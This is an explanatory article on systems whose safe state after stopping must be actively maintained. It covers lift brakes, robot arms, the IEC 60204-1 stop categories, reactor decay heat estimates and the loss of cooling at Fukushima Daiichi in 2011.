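# Decay heat and other safe states that still need active function

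## Safe states that last by themselves and safe states that must be maintained

In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition of a system in which the risk of serious harm is acceptably low. Stopping a machine is usually enough to put it in a safe state. A bench drill, for example, is harmless once unplugged. But some systems remain dangerous after they stop. The leading example is the nuclear reactor, whose fuel still gives off heat after shutdown and must be cooled. Similarly, an aircraft with dead engines still needs a pilot, and a driverless car that has stopped in a live traffic lane may need a person to move it. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps maintain a safe state, for instance by controlling a reactor's cooling, pausing the AI may remove a function needed for safety.

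### A lift and a robot arm

A stopped lift shows how a safe state can last by itself. In a common type of lift brake, springs supply the braking force. Elevator World's *Trends for Elevator Drives and Consequences for Safety Brakes* describes how an electromagnet releases the brake by pulling a metal disk against the springs, which frees the rotor to turn. If the power fails, the magnetic field collapses, the springs close the brake and the cabin stays where it is without anyone having to act. In Washington State, the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 296-96-24547* (2018) requires lift brakes to engage mechanically and release electrically, and also to engage on faults such as a short circuit.

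A robot arm that holds up a load with its motor alone has to push up exactly as hard as gravity pulls down. The motor is a servo, meaning that a sensor reports the arm's position and a controller adjusts the current to correct any error. Kollmorgen, writing about servo systems for vertical loads, describes tiny adjustments that never settle into complete rest. If the motor loses power, the load drops. Heavier arms therefore have holding brakes, and the *Operating manual* for troubleshooting ABB's IRC5 robot controller warns that an arm without working brakes may collapse and kill a person standing beneath it.

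The lift cabin is in a passive safe state, one that lasts with no power, control or supervision. The load on the motor is in a maintained safe state, one that lasts only while some power, control or supervision continues. The sustaining function is whatever has to continue, here the motor's upward push. Grace time is the time between losing the sustaining function and the start of serious harm. It is less than half a second for a load one metre above somebody's hand, and hours or days for other systems.

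Real machines often combine the two kinds of safe state. The Mecademic Meca500 is a robot arm weighing under 5 kg, with brakes on only the three joints nearest its base. *Safety*, a chapter of Mecademic's manual, explains that an emergency stop locks those three joints and leaves the outer three free, so the tool slowly sinks. The braked joints also creep, so an arm left stretched out with a heavy payload gradually comes down. Mecademic tells users to move the arm to a pose that puts little strain on the joints before leaving it off for long.

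For decades, engineering standards have included safe states that need upkeep. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and a safe state as the state of the equipment when it has achieved safety. A note adds that some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the equipment, for a short time or indefinitely, and that equipment may pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. For example, a motor that holds a load for the second or so before a brake closes keeps the equipment in an intermediate safe state.

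### The definition in symbols

Let S be the set of safe conditions, those in which serious harm has not begun. Let t be the time since the system stopped, and let u be what its active functions are doing (pumping, steering, watching), with u = 0 when all of them are off. Let xᵤ(t) be the system's condition at time t if the active functions do u, so x₀(t) is its condition if they are all off. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to" and ∉ means "does not belong to".

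- The state is passive if x₀(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0.
- The state is maintained if some continued action u gives xᵤ(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0, but x₀(t) ∉ S at some t.
- The grace time T is the earliest t at which x₀(t) ∉ S. In a passive state no such t exists, and T is infinite.

For the load on the motor, x₀(t) is the path of a falling object. The load falls from height h in time T = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. If h is one metre, T is about 0.45 seconds.

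The falling load also shows that a system can be in S without being in a safe state. Until the load lands it has hurt nobody, so it is still in S, but no available action will keep it there. For a similar reason, T is an outer limit for restoring the sustaining function. A motor that regains power when the load is a centimetre above the hand cannot stop it in time. The function must be restored before T, by a margin that depends on how quickly it takes effect.

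The symbols treat uncertain outcomes as certain. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, points out that the brake in the drive motor is usually the only thing holding up a vertical machine axis at standstill, and that wear or oil can weaken the brake until the axis sinks or falls. A passive state can therefore fail too, though not for lack of electricity or attention.

The nuclear industry uses a term closely related to grace time. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1991, defines the "grace period" as the time after an accident during which a safety function continues without any action by staff. If automatic pumps can cool a plant for a day with nobody in the control room, the IAEA's grace period is a day. But if the pumps lose power, the grace time in the sense used here may be far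 shorter.

### Why a stop can create the hazard

Whether a stop leaves a system in a safe state depends on what happens next. Robotiq's E-Pick is a vacuum gripper that a robot uses to lift objects. Robotiq explains that with one type of connection, an emergency stop of the robot cuts the gripper's 24-volt supply. The vacuum is lost at once, and the object falls even though every part has worked as intended. Losing pressure has the same effect in hydraulic machines. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists an arm dropping on a worker among the possible results of a leaking line. Even an escalator's stop button can injure riders, as the law professor Oren Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. Perez also notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for AI systems able to "halt in a safe state" but doesn't specify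 what counts as one.

Designers have two broad options, fail-safe and fail-operational design. In a fail-safe design, a failure such as loss of power drives the system or part to a position that the designers chose as safe. Spring-applied lift brakes are the textbook case, and Elevator World's *Optimized Elevator Brakes for the New Standards* describes them this way. A fail-operational design keeps the necessary function going after a failure. For example, Robotiq advises connecting the gripper to an uninterruptible power supply so that the vacuum lasts long enough for someone to deal with the load.

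The IAEA calls something "fail-safe" only with respect to a stated failure, and only if that failure leads directly to safety. A lift brake is fail-safe with respect to a power cut but not with respect to oil on its linings. A backup supply that takes over when the main one fails does not make the gripper fail-safe in this sense, because safety then depends on a second device working. The IEC went further and did not use the concept in its 1997 draft. It considered "fail safe" useful where complexity is fairly low and the failure modes are well defined, but inappropriate for the full range of systems the standard had to cover, including those run by software.

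Fail-safe design works only if the system has a passive safe state to fail into. An aircraft at cruising altitude has none within reach, so its designers must ensure that the necessary functions keep working at least until it is on the ground.

### Stop categories in IEC 60204-1

Most industrial safety controls treat "no power" as the safe state. Pilz, which makes such controls, considers this correct wherever removing power removes the danger, but warns that a hard stop may create new hazards. IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows for both situations. It sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the actuators' power, where actuators are the parts that move the machine.

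| Stop category | Power during the stop | Power after the stop | What happens to a raised load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off | It falls unless a brake catches it |
| 1 | On, to slow the machine under control | Off | A brake has to hold it |
| 2 | On, to slow the machine under control | On | The motor can go on holding it |

The Meca500's emergency stop belongs to category 1. The motors stay powered for 450 milliseconds so that the arm can slow itself down, which shortens the stop and avoids damage, and then the power supply cuts them off. In a fault-free stop from full speed and payload, the base joint halts within 0.104 seconds and turns 6.2 degrees. If the arm misses the stop signal, Mecademic puts the theoretical worst case at 67 degrees, after which the brakes clamp on a moving arm and permanently damage it.

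Category 2 matters most here because it can leave the machine in a safe state that must be maintained. Under IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, chosen by risk assessment. The IEC allows an exception where cutting the power would create additional risks. The machine may then keep its power after stopping, provided that something monitors the stopped condition and, if that condition fails, removes the power without creating a hazard. There must therefore be a safe way to remove the power, which is true of a load with a spare brake but not of one with no brake. For machines that cannot tolerate a sudden loss of power, the standard refers designers to other protection against electrical hazards, so that nobody needs to switch off the supply in an emergency.

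The stop category alone does not determine which kind of safe state follows. A trolley on a level floor is in a passive safe state after a category 2 stop because it would stay still without the power that remains on. A raised load with a worn brake is not in a safe state after a category 0 stop, which cuts the power, because the brake may not hold it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that water running down from a tank can cool a plant for 72 hours with no electricity or staff, after which the tank is empty. The IAEA would class the cooling system as passive because it needs no outside input to work. But the plant's safe state is a maintained one. With nobody there, x₀(t) leaves S at some point after the tank runs dry, so T is finite, and the sustaining function is refilling the tank. Both labels are correct, because the first describes the equipment and the second describes the plant over time.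 Someone who hears "passive cooling" may wrongly conclude that nobody ever needs to come. The IAEA had the same worry about the phrase "walkaway safe" and advised people to state the length of the grace period instead.

If T had to be infinite, no state would count as passive, since springs corrode and concrete cracks. In practice, a state is passive if T is greater than H, the time for which the hazard persists. A raised load never gets lighter, so its brake has to hold until someone lowers the load. Radioactive heat fades, so a reactor's maintained safe state can become passive once the remaining heat can escape unaided.

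The other difficulty is that a state can be safe for the equipment but not for people. Suppose a robot arm has pinned a worker against a fixture and a colleague has hit the emergency stop. The brakes are on and the machine could stay like that for a week without damage, but the arm is still pressing on the worker. Releasing the brakes may make things worse, and Interactive Training Systems' *Robot Safety* tells rescuers to check first that the weight of the arm will not increase the pressure on the trapped person. The definition handles this case only if S covers people as well as equipment. It would under the IEC's 1997 draft, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, so a condition that is crushing someone lies outside S.

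The design choice is still hard when S includes people. Mecademic leaves the Meca500's outer joints free after a stop because this lowers the risk of pinning someone, but it also lets the tool sink, which is a hazard if the tool is a needle or a soldering iron. Locking those joints would hold the tool in place but raise the risk of pinning someone.

### Dependence on power, control and supervision

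A maintained safe state can depend on power, control or supervision, and often on more than one. Dependence on power is the simplest. The vacuum gripper needs its 24-volt supply, and a backup battery delays the loss of power only until it runs out.

Control means commands that respond to the system's condition. A servo with full power but a broken position sensor cannot hold a load steady and may throw it. IEC 60204-1 covers loss of control in radio-operated machines. The machine must check its link to the operator and stop automatically once the link has been down for a time set in the risk assessment. A note adds that some machines have to reach a predetermined state before they stop, because the automatic stop could itself be hazardous.

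Supervision means that a person or device watches the state and corrects it if it drifts. For example, someone has to inspect the brake for oil or refill the tank. This dependence is easy to overlook because nothing happens for a long time after supervision ends.

The grace time depends on which function is lost, so a figure for it means little unless that function is known. A load held by a servo stays safe for a fraction of a second without power or control, while a load held by a brake might stay safe for months without an inspection. Functions can also fail together. A power cut usually disables electronic control too, though control can fail while the power stays on.

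The IAEA's 1991 document grades passive safety systems by how little they need from outside. In category A, nothing moves and no signal or power comes in; the metal cladding around nuclear fuel is an example. Category B allows moving fluid, such as water that circulates because it is hot, and category C allows moving parts such as check valves. (The IAEA's later *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* says check valves need special consideration before anyone labels them active or passive.) Category D allows an automatic signal and a battery to start the process, for instance by opening a valve, after which gravity or stored pressure drives the system. A category D system can therefore depend briefly on control and stored power, but not on an operator to start it by hand. The IAEA does not treat a lower category as necessarily worse. Active designs with variable controls can do the job more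 precisely, which the IAEA thought might be particularly desirable in managing an accident.

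## Decay heat: how much there is and how long it lasts

A reactor that has just shut down must still be cooled to stay safe, because its fission products give off heat as they decay. In a reactor the size of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 2, this decay heat is about 150 megawatts (MW) one second after shutdown and about 1 MW a year later.

### Why control rods stop the chain reaction but not the heat

In fission, a neutron strikes a uranium or plutonium nucleus, which splits into two smaller nuclei, the fission products, and releases two or three more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more nuclei, continuing the chain reaction. Most of the energy released turns into heat at once. *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011), a background note from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, attributes about 80% of the energy to the fission products, which fly apart and come to rest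 within the fuel.

Control rods absorb neutrons. With all the rods in, too few neutrons remain to sustain the chain reaction, and fission almost stops, though a little continues for a few minutes because some neutrons are released late. But the fission products are still in the fuel, and many of them are unstable. As Yoshida (2011) explains in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, uranium has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, while stable nuclei of medium weight have about 1.3 or 1.4, so the fission products form with too many neutrons. They then undergo beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron, often with gamma rays. The fuel absorbs most of this radiation and warms up. The rods can't slow beta decay because it doesn't need an incoming neutron.

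Yoshida counts about 800 nuclides (kinds of nucleus) among the fission products that contribute to decay heat. Each has its own half-life, the time in which half of its nuclei decay. Actinides, the group of heavy elements that includes uranium and plutonium, produce a smaller amount of heat. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and becomes uranium-239. This decays to neptunium-239 with a half-life of 23.5 minutes, and neptunium-239 decays to plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.36 days.

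### The Way–Wigner approximation

In 1948 the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for the heat from fission products:

P/P₀ = 0.066 [t^-0.2 − (t + T)^-0.2]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds for which the reactor had been running. (T stood for grace time in the previous section. From here on it means operating time.)

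The products of a single fission give off heat at a rate that falls roughly as s^-1.2, where s is the number of seconds since that fission. At time t after shutdown, the latest fissions happened t seconds ago and the earliest t + T seconds ago, so integrating 0.0132 s^-1.2 between those limits gives the formula. The second term matters little at first because short-lived nuclides, which dominate the early heat, reach a steady level soon after startup. Long-lived nuclides keep accumulating for years. Yoshida finds almost no difference in decay heat just after shutdown between fuel that has run for one year and fuel that has run for five, but a threefold difference a year later.

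This example uses a reactor with a thermal power of 2,381 MW, the rating that *Radionuclide Inventory and Decay Heat Quantification Methodology for Severe Accident Simulations* (Cardoni, 2014) gives for Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi. Unit 2 had been running for only 113 days since its last refuelling, but about four-fifths of its fuel assemblies had already spent earlier periods in the core. By Cardoni's figures, each tonne of fuel had produced an average of 22,950 megawatt-days of heat. At 25.6 MW per tonne, that is equivalent to about 900 days at full power. The table therefore uses T = 900 days and lists the results beside the nearest entries in KIT's published table for Units 2 and 3.

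| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Nearest KIT figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 153 MW | 156.8 MW at shutdown |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 26 MW | 32.5 MW at 44 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.51% | 12 MW | 15.5 MW at 29 hours |
| 1 week | 0.29% | 6.8 MW | 10.5 MW at 9 days |
| 1 month (30 days) | 0.17% | 4.1 MW | 8.8 MW at 21 days |
| 1 year | 0.046% | 1.1 MW | 5.0 MW at 1 year |

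The two sets of figures are close at first but end up differing by almost a factor of five, because KIT's percentages fit 0.066 t^-0.2 without the second term. Leaving that term out is equivalent to assuming the reactor had been running forever. This makes little difference in the first hour, but it overstates the heat after a month, and by much more after a year.

### How the licensing standard differs

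Engineers who need to show a regulator that a cooling system is adequate use a more detailed method, ANS-5.1. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors* (2014), covers times up to 10^10 seconds (about 300 years) after shutdown. *Appendix K Decay Heat Standards*, a paper by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, describes the method. The standard adds up 23 exponential terms for each of four nuclides that undergo fission (uranium-235, uranium-238, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241). Users can enter the reactor's actual operating history as a series of periods at constant power. The standard also includes heat from actinides and estimates the uncertainty.

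Another correction, which the Way–Wigner formula leaves out, accounts for neutron capture in the fission products. For example, stable caesium-133 can capture a neutron while the reactor is running and become radioactive caesium-134. Yoshida finds that neutron capture raises the fission-product heat by more than 30% about three years after shutdown.

Worked examples from the standard's 2005 edition, which the American Nuclear Society later corrected in an erratum, provide a rough check on the Way–Wigner formula. They assume a different operating history from the 900 days used here, so the results shouldn't match exactly. Seventeen minutes after shutdown, the formula gives 1.5% of full power and the standard gives 2.0%. After 28 hours the figures are 0.49% and 0.56%, and most of that gap is heat from actinides, which the formula omits. After 12 days both give 0.24%. After 116 days the formula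 is higher, at 0.09% against 0.07%, and after three years it gives about twice the standard's figure. The formula is therefore accurate enough for estimating how many hours the water will last, but not for designing a pump.

Licensing calculations may also deliberately overstate the heat. Calculations under Appendix K, part of the US rules on emergency cooling, use a 1971 draft of the standard, assume the reactor had been running forever, and multiply the fission-product heat by 1.2. In the NRC's comparison, this method gives 1.33% of full power at 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), while a detailed computer calculation for a typical boiling-water fuel assembly gives 1.01%. Since 1988 the rules have also allowed realistic calculations.

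Even the detailed calculations have some error. Cardoni's heat curves for the Fukushima reactors differ by 1% to 10% from those of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant. Direct measurements are scarce for long cooling times. Yoshida reports one experiment on fuel from Japan's Joyo reactor, 24 to 258 days after shutdown, where the calculated heat was about 10% below the measured value.

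### Why no single half-life fits

Decay heat takes longer to halve as time passes, because short-lived nuclides supply most of it at first and soon disappear, leaving those that decay more slowly. Popular explanations, including Touran (2011), an otherwise sound introduction by a nuclear engineer, often describe the fall as exponential, which would mean that the heat halves at equal intervals. That is true of each nuclide by itself but not of the mixture. According to Yoshida, the heat from uranium-235's fission products takes eight hours to fall to a tenth of its initial value and four months to fall to a hundredth. With a single half-life, it would reach a hundredth after sixteen hours.

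The first term of the Way–Wigner formula gives a better rule of thumb. Since 32^-0.2 is one half, the heat halves whenever the time since shutdown grows 32-fold. Starting from one second after shutdown, it halves at about 32 seconds, 17 minutes, 9 hours and 12 days. The second term makes the heat fall somewhat faster at later times.

About 140 days after shutdown, praseodymium-144 is the largest contributor to uranium-235's fission-product heat, at 34%, although its half-life is only 17.3 minutes. Its parent, cerium-144, has a half-life of 285 days and continually decays into more of it.

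Calculating decay heat with a single half-life can give a dangerously low answer. *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, offers a single-half-life formula as a rough approximation. In its example, a reactor that had been running at 120 MW starts with 8.4 MW of decay heat, which halves every hour. After twelve hours, this formula gives only about 2 kW, while the Way–Wigner formula with T = 900 days gives about 730 kW, more than 300 times as much. According to the handbook, decay heat may fall to about 1% of the earlier power within the first day, which here would be 1.2 MW. A single half-life can describe a short stretch of the curve, but extending this one to twelve hours would wrongly suggest that the reactor hardly needed cooling.

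### How long the water lasts

Suppose the 2,381 MW reactor loses all cooling one day after shutdown, with 100 tonnes of water above the top of the fuel. The water is already at 100 °C and atmospheric pressure, the steam escapes, and nobody adds water. The 100 tonnes is a round number chosen for the example, and the results scale with it.

1. The decay heat is 0.505% of 2,381 MW, or 12.0 MW.
2. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes 2.26 megajoules, so 12.0 MW boils off 5.3 kilograms a second, or about 19 tonnes an hour.
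3. At that rate, 100 tonnes last about 5.2 hours, after which the top of the fuel is uncovered.

If the same thing happens 30 days after shutdown, the decay heat is 4.1 MW, which boils off about 6.5 tonnes an hour, so the water lasts more than 15 hours. The reactor has been shut down for 30 times as long, but the time available to restore cooling has only tripled. If cooling had failed at the moment of shutdown, the same water would have lasted about two hours.

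These times are approximate. Using the standard's 0.56% instead of 0.505% shortens the first case from 5.2 hours to 4.7. Pressure has a larger effect. At about 7 megapascals, a typical operating pressure for a boiling-water reactor, a kilogram of water takes only about two-thirds as much heat to boil, so a given mass boils away sooner.

The grace time is somewhat longer than the time to uncover the fuel, because bare fuel needs time to heat up. According to KIT, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel oxidise rapidly above about 1,200 °C and melt at about 1,850 °C, and the fuel melts between about 2,400 and 2,860 °C. Uncovering is still a sensible deadline for planning, since water that arrives later has to cool fuel that is already overheating.

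Preventing all this takes a modest amount of water, but people or equipment must supply it continuously. One day after shutdown, about 17 tonnes an hour of water at 20 °C (less than five litres a second) would replace what boils away.

### Hot shutdown and cold shutdown

In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor's water is still well above 100 °C, and only pressure keeps it from boiling. In cold shutdown, the water is below its normal boiling point (the exact limit depends on the country and the reactor type), so staff can release the pressure and open the vessel to refuel.

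The "cold" in "cold shutdown" refers to the temperature of the water. Two identical reactors that shut down at the same moment produce the same decay heat, even if one is in hot shutdown and the other in cold shutdown. The cold one stays cold only because its cooling system removes the heat as fast as the fuel produces it.

Suppose the reactor in the example is in cold shutdown one day after it stopped, with 200 tonnes of water in the vessel at 50 °C, half of it above the top of the fuel. Without cooling, the water warms by about 52 °C an hour and starts to boil after 58 minutes. Cold shutdown therefore adds only about an hour to the 5.2 hours calculated above. If cooling is lost 30 days after the reactor stopped, the water takes nearly three hours to reach boiling, which brings the total to about 18 hours.

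Operators can use this warming to measure decay heat. The Department of Energy's handbook describes a small reactor three days after shutdown, with two heat exchangers that can each remove 12,000 British thermal units (Btu) an hour. Staff want to take one out of service for maintenance, so they briefly turn off the cooling to check whether the other would be enough. The temperature rises by 0.8 °F an hour, which, given the mass of coolant, implies 15,360 Btu an hour of decay heat. That is more than one heat exchanger can remove, so the maintenance has to wait.

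In December 2011, nine months after the accident, the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi reached what TEPCO's *Estimation of status inside reactor pressure vessels and containment vessels* (2021) calls a cold shutdown state, but they still needed water after that.

### Spent fuel pools and dry casks

Fuel still needs cooling after it leaves the reactor. At each refuelling, staff replace part of the core (about a fifth in Unit 2's last refuelling, by Cardoni's count) and move the old fuel under water to a spent fuel pool. Pumps circulate the pool's water through heat exchangers. The water also shields workers from radiation, so if enough of it is lost, radiation can keep people away from the pool before any fuel is uncovered.

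Grace times are much longer for a spent fuel pool because the fuel is older and the pool holds far more water than a reactor vessel. A committee of the American Nuclear Society cites a calculation from NUREG-1738, an NRC study of spent fuel pools, in which the water takes a little more than ten days to boil down to three feet (about 0.9 metres) above fuel that left the reactor a year earlier. The committee considers this estimate conservative, partly because it assumes that the pool holds fuel from two reactors, of a kind that gives off more heat. However, the estimate covers only boiling, and a leak could empty the pool sooner. Fuel fresh from the core would also boil the water away faster.

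Fuel eventually cools enough to be stored without water. Wright (2011), in *Decay heat in Fukushima reactors*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that people usually talk of moving fuel to dry casks when it is about five years old. By then its heat has fallen to about 2% of the level in the first days after shutdown. A dry cask is a heavy sealed container that loses its heat to the surrounding air without pumps or electricity. Fuel in an intact cask is therefore in a passive safe state, although it is still radioactive and warm. Yoshida puts the heat from fission products after ten years at 1/2,000 of its initial value, which would be nearly 80 kilowatts for the whole core in the example.

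## Fukushima Daiichi: shut-down reactors without power

On 11 March 2011 a major earthquake struck north-eastern Japan, and Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. Their fuel later melted because a tsunami cut off the power for their cooling systems. After the tsunami, Unit 1's safe state depended on open valves, Unit 2's on a steam-driven pump that had to keep running with nobody able to control it, and Unit 3's on its batteries lasting.

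### From the earthquake to the blackout

The earthquake began at 14:46, and the control rods entered all three reactors within about a minute. The shaking also cut off-site power, the plant's supply from the grid. *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), a study by a Science Council of Japan working group, lists a collapsed transmission tower, damaged circuit breakers and cables that swung into contact. The main steam valves then closed automatically, separating the reactors from the turbines and condensers that normally take their heat. By 14:48 the emergency diesel generators were running.

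At that point decay heat removal was working normally, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), a study by a US expert committee. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry suspected that the shaking had already caused a small leak in Unit 1, but Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, disagreed. Its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) found no sign of a leak in the plant's data and calculated that any leak consistent with the data would have released at most 2.3 tonnes of coolant in ten hours. The reactor held about 205 cubic metres, so such a leak could not explain the meltdown.

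The first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27. A larger one, 14 to 15 metres high, flooded the site at about 15:36. The plant's design allowed for only 5.7 metres. Seawater disabled the cooling pumps on the shore, most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributes power. Three of the plant's 13 diesel generators were air-cooled and survived, but only the one at Unit 6 could still deliver power. The switchgear for the other two, which served Units 2 and 4, had flooded.

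A reactor of this kind uses alternating current for its large pumps. Batteries supply direct current to the instruments, the control circuits and some valves. All three reactors were now in station blackout, the loss of both off-site power and the plant's own emergency alternating current. Units 1 and 2 also lost direct current.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of alternating current | 15:37 | 15:41 | 15:38 |
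| Loss of direct current | By about 15:50 | By about 15:50 | Batteries ran down from the evening of 12 March |
| Cooling system left | Isolation condenser | RCIC pump | RCIC pump, then HPCI pump |
| Running time after the blackout | Little or none | About 70 hours | About 20 hours, then about 14 hours |
| Start of core damage, in hours after the earthquake | 4 to 7 | 75 to 85 | 36 to 40 |

The core damage estimates come from the timeline in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (National Research Council, 2014), a chapter of the same study. RCIC (reactor core isolation cooling) and HPCI (high-pressure coolant injection) are pumps that run on the reactor's own steam.

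### Unit 1's isolation condenser

An isolation condenser cools a reactor without a pump. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a heat exchanger in a body of water above the reactor. Steam rises from the reactor through a supply pipe, condenses in the heat exchanger and runs back as water through a return pipe. The surrounding water eventually boils and vents to the air, so someone has to refill it after about eight hours.

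Unit 1 had two of these condensers, A and B, each with four motor-driven valves. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor vessel, and ran on alternating current. Valves 2 and 3 were outside it and ran on direct current. In standby, valve 3, on the return pipe, was closed and the rest were open, so opening valve 3 started the cooling.

Both condensers started automatically at 14:52. Operators stopped them at 15:03 by closing valves 3A and 3B. After that they used only condenser A, opening valve 3A at 15:17, 15:24 and 15:32 for about two minutes each time. They last closed it at 15:34, about three minutes before the unit lost alternating current, so neither condenser was cooling the reactor when the power failed.

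The investigations differ on why the operators stopped both condensers at 15:03. TEPCO said the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour, a limit that protects the metal from thermal stress. The parliamentary inquiry rejected this explanation and reported that operators had testified they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling quickly. The Nuclear Regulation Authority wanted to examine the testimony, but the library that held it refused access. Either reason would have justified closing the valves at the time, since the operators still had power and could reopen them from the control room.

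### How a loss of power closed the valves

The condenser's pipes carry reactor steam out of the containment. If one broke, radioactive steam would escape and the reactor would lose water, so Unit 1 had a circuit to detect breaks. Sensors on the inside and outside of a bend in the pipe measured a pressure difference that grew with the flow. If the flow was fast enough to suggest a break, the circuit signaled all four of that condenser's valves to close.

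The designers made this circuit fail-safe. Current normally flowed through it, and detecting a break interrupted the current, which signaled the valves to close. A loss of direct current therefore produced the same signal.

But the valves needed power while they moved, which took up to 15 seconds for valves on direct current and up to 20 seconds for those on alternating current. The valves closed if the detection circuit lost power first, but a valve stayed where it was if its motor lost power first. So at Unit 1, the outcome depended on the order in which seawater reached the electrical panels.

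The Nuclear Regulation Authority reconstructed the valve positions from site visits and from a data recorder that stopped at 15:36:59.

| Valve | Motor supply | Just before the blackout | After the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A (inside) | Alternating current | Open | Unclear |
| 2A (outside) | Direct current | Open | Closed |
| 3A (outside) | Direct current | Closed by operators at 15:34 | Closed |
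| 1B and 4B (inside) | Alternating current | Open | Probably still open |
| 2B (outside) | Direct current | Open | Closed |
| 3B (outside) | Direct current | Closed by operators at 15:03 | Closed |

Valves 1B and 4B had already lost power to their motors when the recorder stopped, apparently before they received any signal to close. Valves 1A and 4A were on a different supply, which was still live when the recorder stopped. The regulator could not tell whether that supply stayed live longer than the detection circuit.

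If this reconstruction is right, only two closed valves kept condenser B from working. Both were outside the containment and ran on direct current. The Science Council of Japan suggests that opening them with a portable battery might have started the condenser. But the operators had no way of knowing this, because the blackout had also disabled the valve indicators.

### Where the investigations disagree

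The Japanese government's inquiry concluded that the fail-safe signal had closed valves 1A and 4A almost completely, leaving too little steam flow to cool the reactor. The parliamentary inquiry thought this impossible, arguing that the direct current could not have failed first because alternating current charges the batteries. It thought the condenser performed poorly that evening because hydrogen from the damaged core had blocked its narrow tubes.

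The Nuclear Regulation Authority found a flaw in the parliamentary inquiry's first argument. Water in a direct-current panel can cut off the detection circuit even while alternating current is still available elsewhere. The government's sequence of events was therefore possible, but the regulator could not confirm that it happened or rule out hydrogen as an additional cause.

In October 2011, TEPCO found condenser A's tank 65% full, compared with a normal level of about 80%. The condenser's use before the blackout accounts for less than one percentage point of the difference, so some steam probably reached it after the blackout, which would mean that valves 1A and 4A were not fully closed. But most of the water was still there, so the condenser can't have removed much heat. The gauges may also have been wrong by a few points, since condenser B's read 85%, higher than before the accident.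 The National Research Council thought valves 1A and 4A had probably closed most of the way, though as of 2014 nobody had been able to inspect them.

The Science Council of Japan argues that a "fail-as-is" design, in which valves stay in position when they lose power, would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours after the tsunami. This can't be right as stated, because the Council's own appendix records that the operators had closed valve 3A at 15:34. With such a design, valve 3A would have been the only obstacle in condenser A. The operators reopened it at 18:18, about half an hour before core damage began by TEPCO's estimate, so cooling might have resumed just in time or slightly too late.

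### Safe for the pipe, unsafe for the reactor

No default position for the valves on Unit 1's condenser could serve both of their safety functions. The valves had to be closed to keep radioactive steam inside the containment if the condenser's pipe broke. But they had to be open to remove decay heat, so leaving them closed was dangerous if the pipe was intact and the reactor had no other cooling.

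The valves were fail-safe only for a broken pipe, which would let the reactor's water escape if they stayed open. The designers' decision to have them close makes sense if other cooling is available when a condenser shuts. TEPCO told the Science Council of Japan that it had never planned for a loss of all power, including direct current.

The same conflict can exist in equipment that nobody suspects. The National Research Council warns that nuclear plants contain many interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action) whose effects are hard to see from the control room. Besides checking that each part fails to its own safe position, someone therefore has to work out what the whole plant will do if all the parts fail that way at once.

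### Lost instruments and a false belief

Without direct current, the displays for Units 1 and 2 went dark. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the final report of the government's Investigation Committee, explains that the main pressure and water-level instruments need a 24-volt supply. Some mechanical pressure gauges work without electricity, but somebody has to go into the reactor building to read them. An operator went in at 20:07 and found that the pressure in Unit 1's reactor was about 7 megapascals (MPa), or 70 times atmospheric pressure.

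At first, Unit 1's operators assumed that the condenser was working. At around 18:00 some direct current returned, and indicator lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. At 18:18 the operators opened both, hoping that the valves inside the containment had not fully shut. They heard steam, saw a plume and told the plant's emergency response centre that the condenser was working. At 18:25 they closed valve 3A again without telling the centre. By about 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser was not working.

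The emergency response centre didn't fully understand this until about 23:50. A probably incorrect reading at 21:19 had added to the confusion by showing 200 millimetres of water above the fuel. TEPCO later estimated that the water had dropped to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and that core damage had begun at about 18:50. By those estimates, Unit 1's grace time was a little over three hours, and it had run out five hours before the centre learned that cooling had stopped.

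The mistake probably delayed the response. By 20:50 workers had prepared a diesel fire pump to inject water, but the pump was too weak to overcome the reactor's pressure. The operators asked the centre for batteries to open the relief valves, which would have released steam and lowered the pressure. The centre did not act on the request for several hours. The National Research Council thinks this may have been because staff there still believed the condenser was working.

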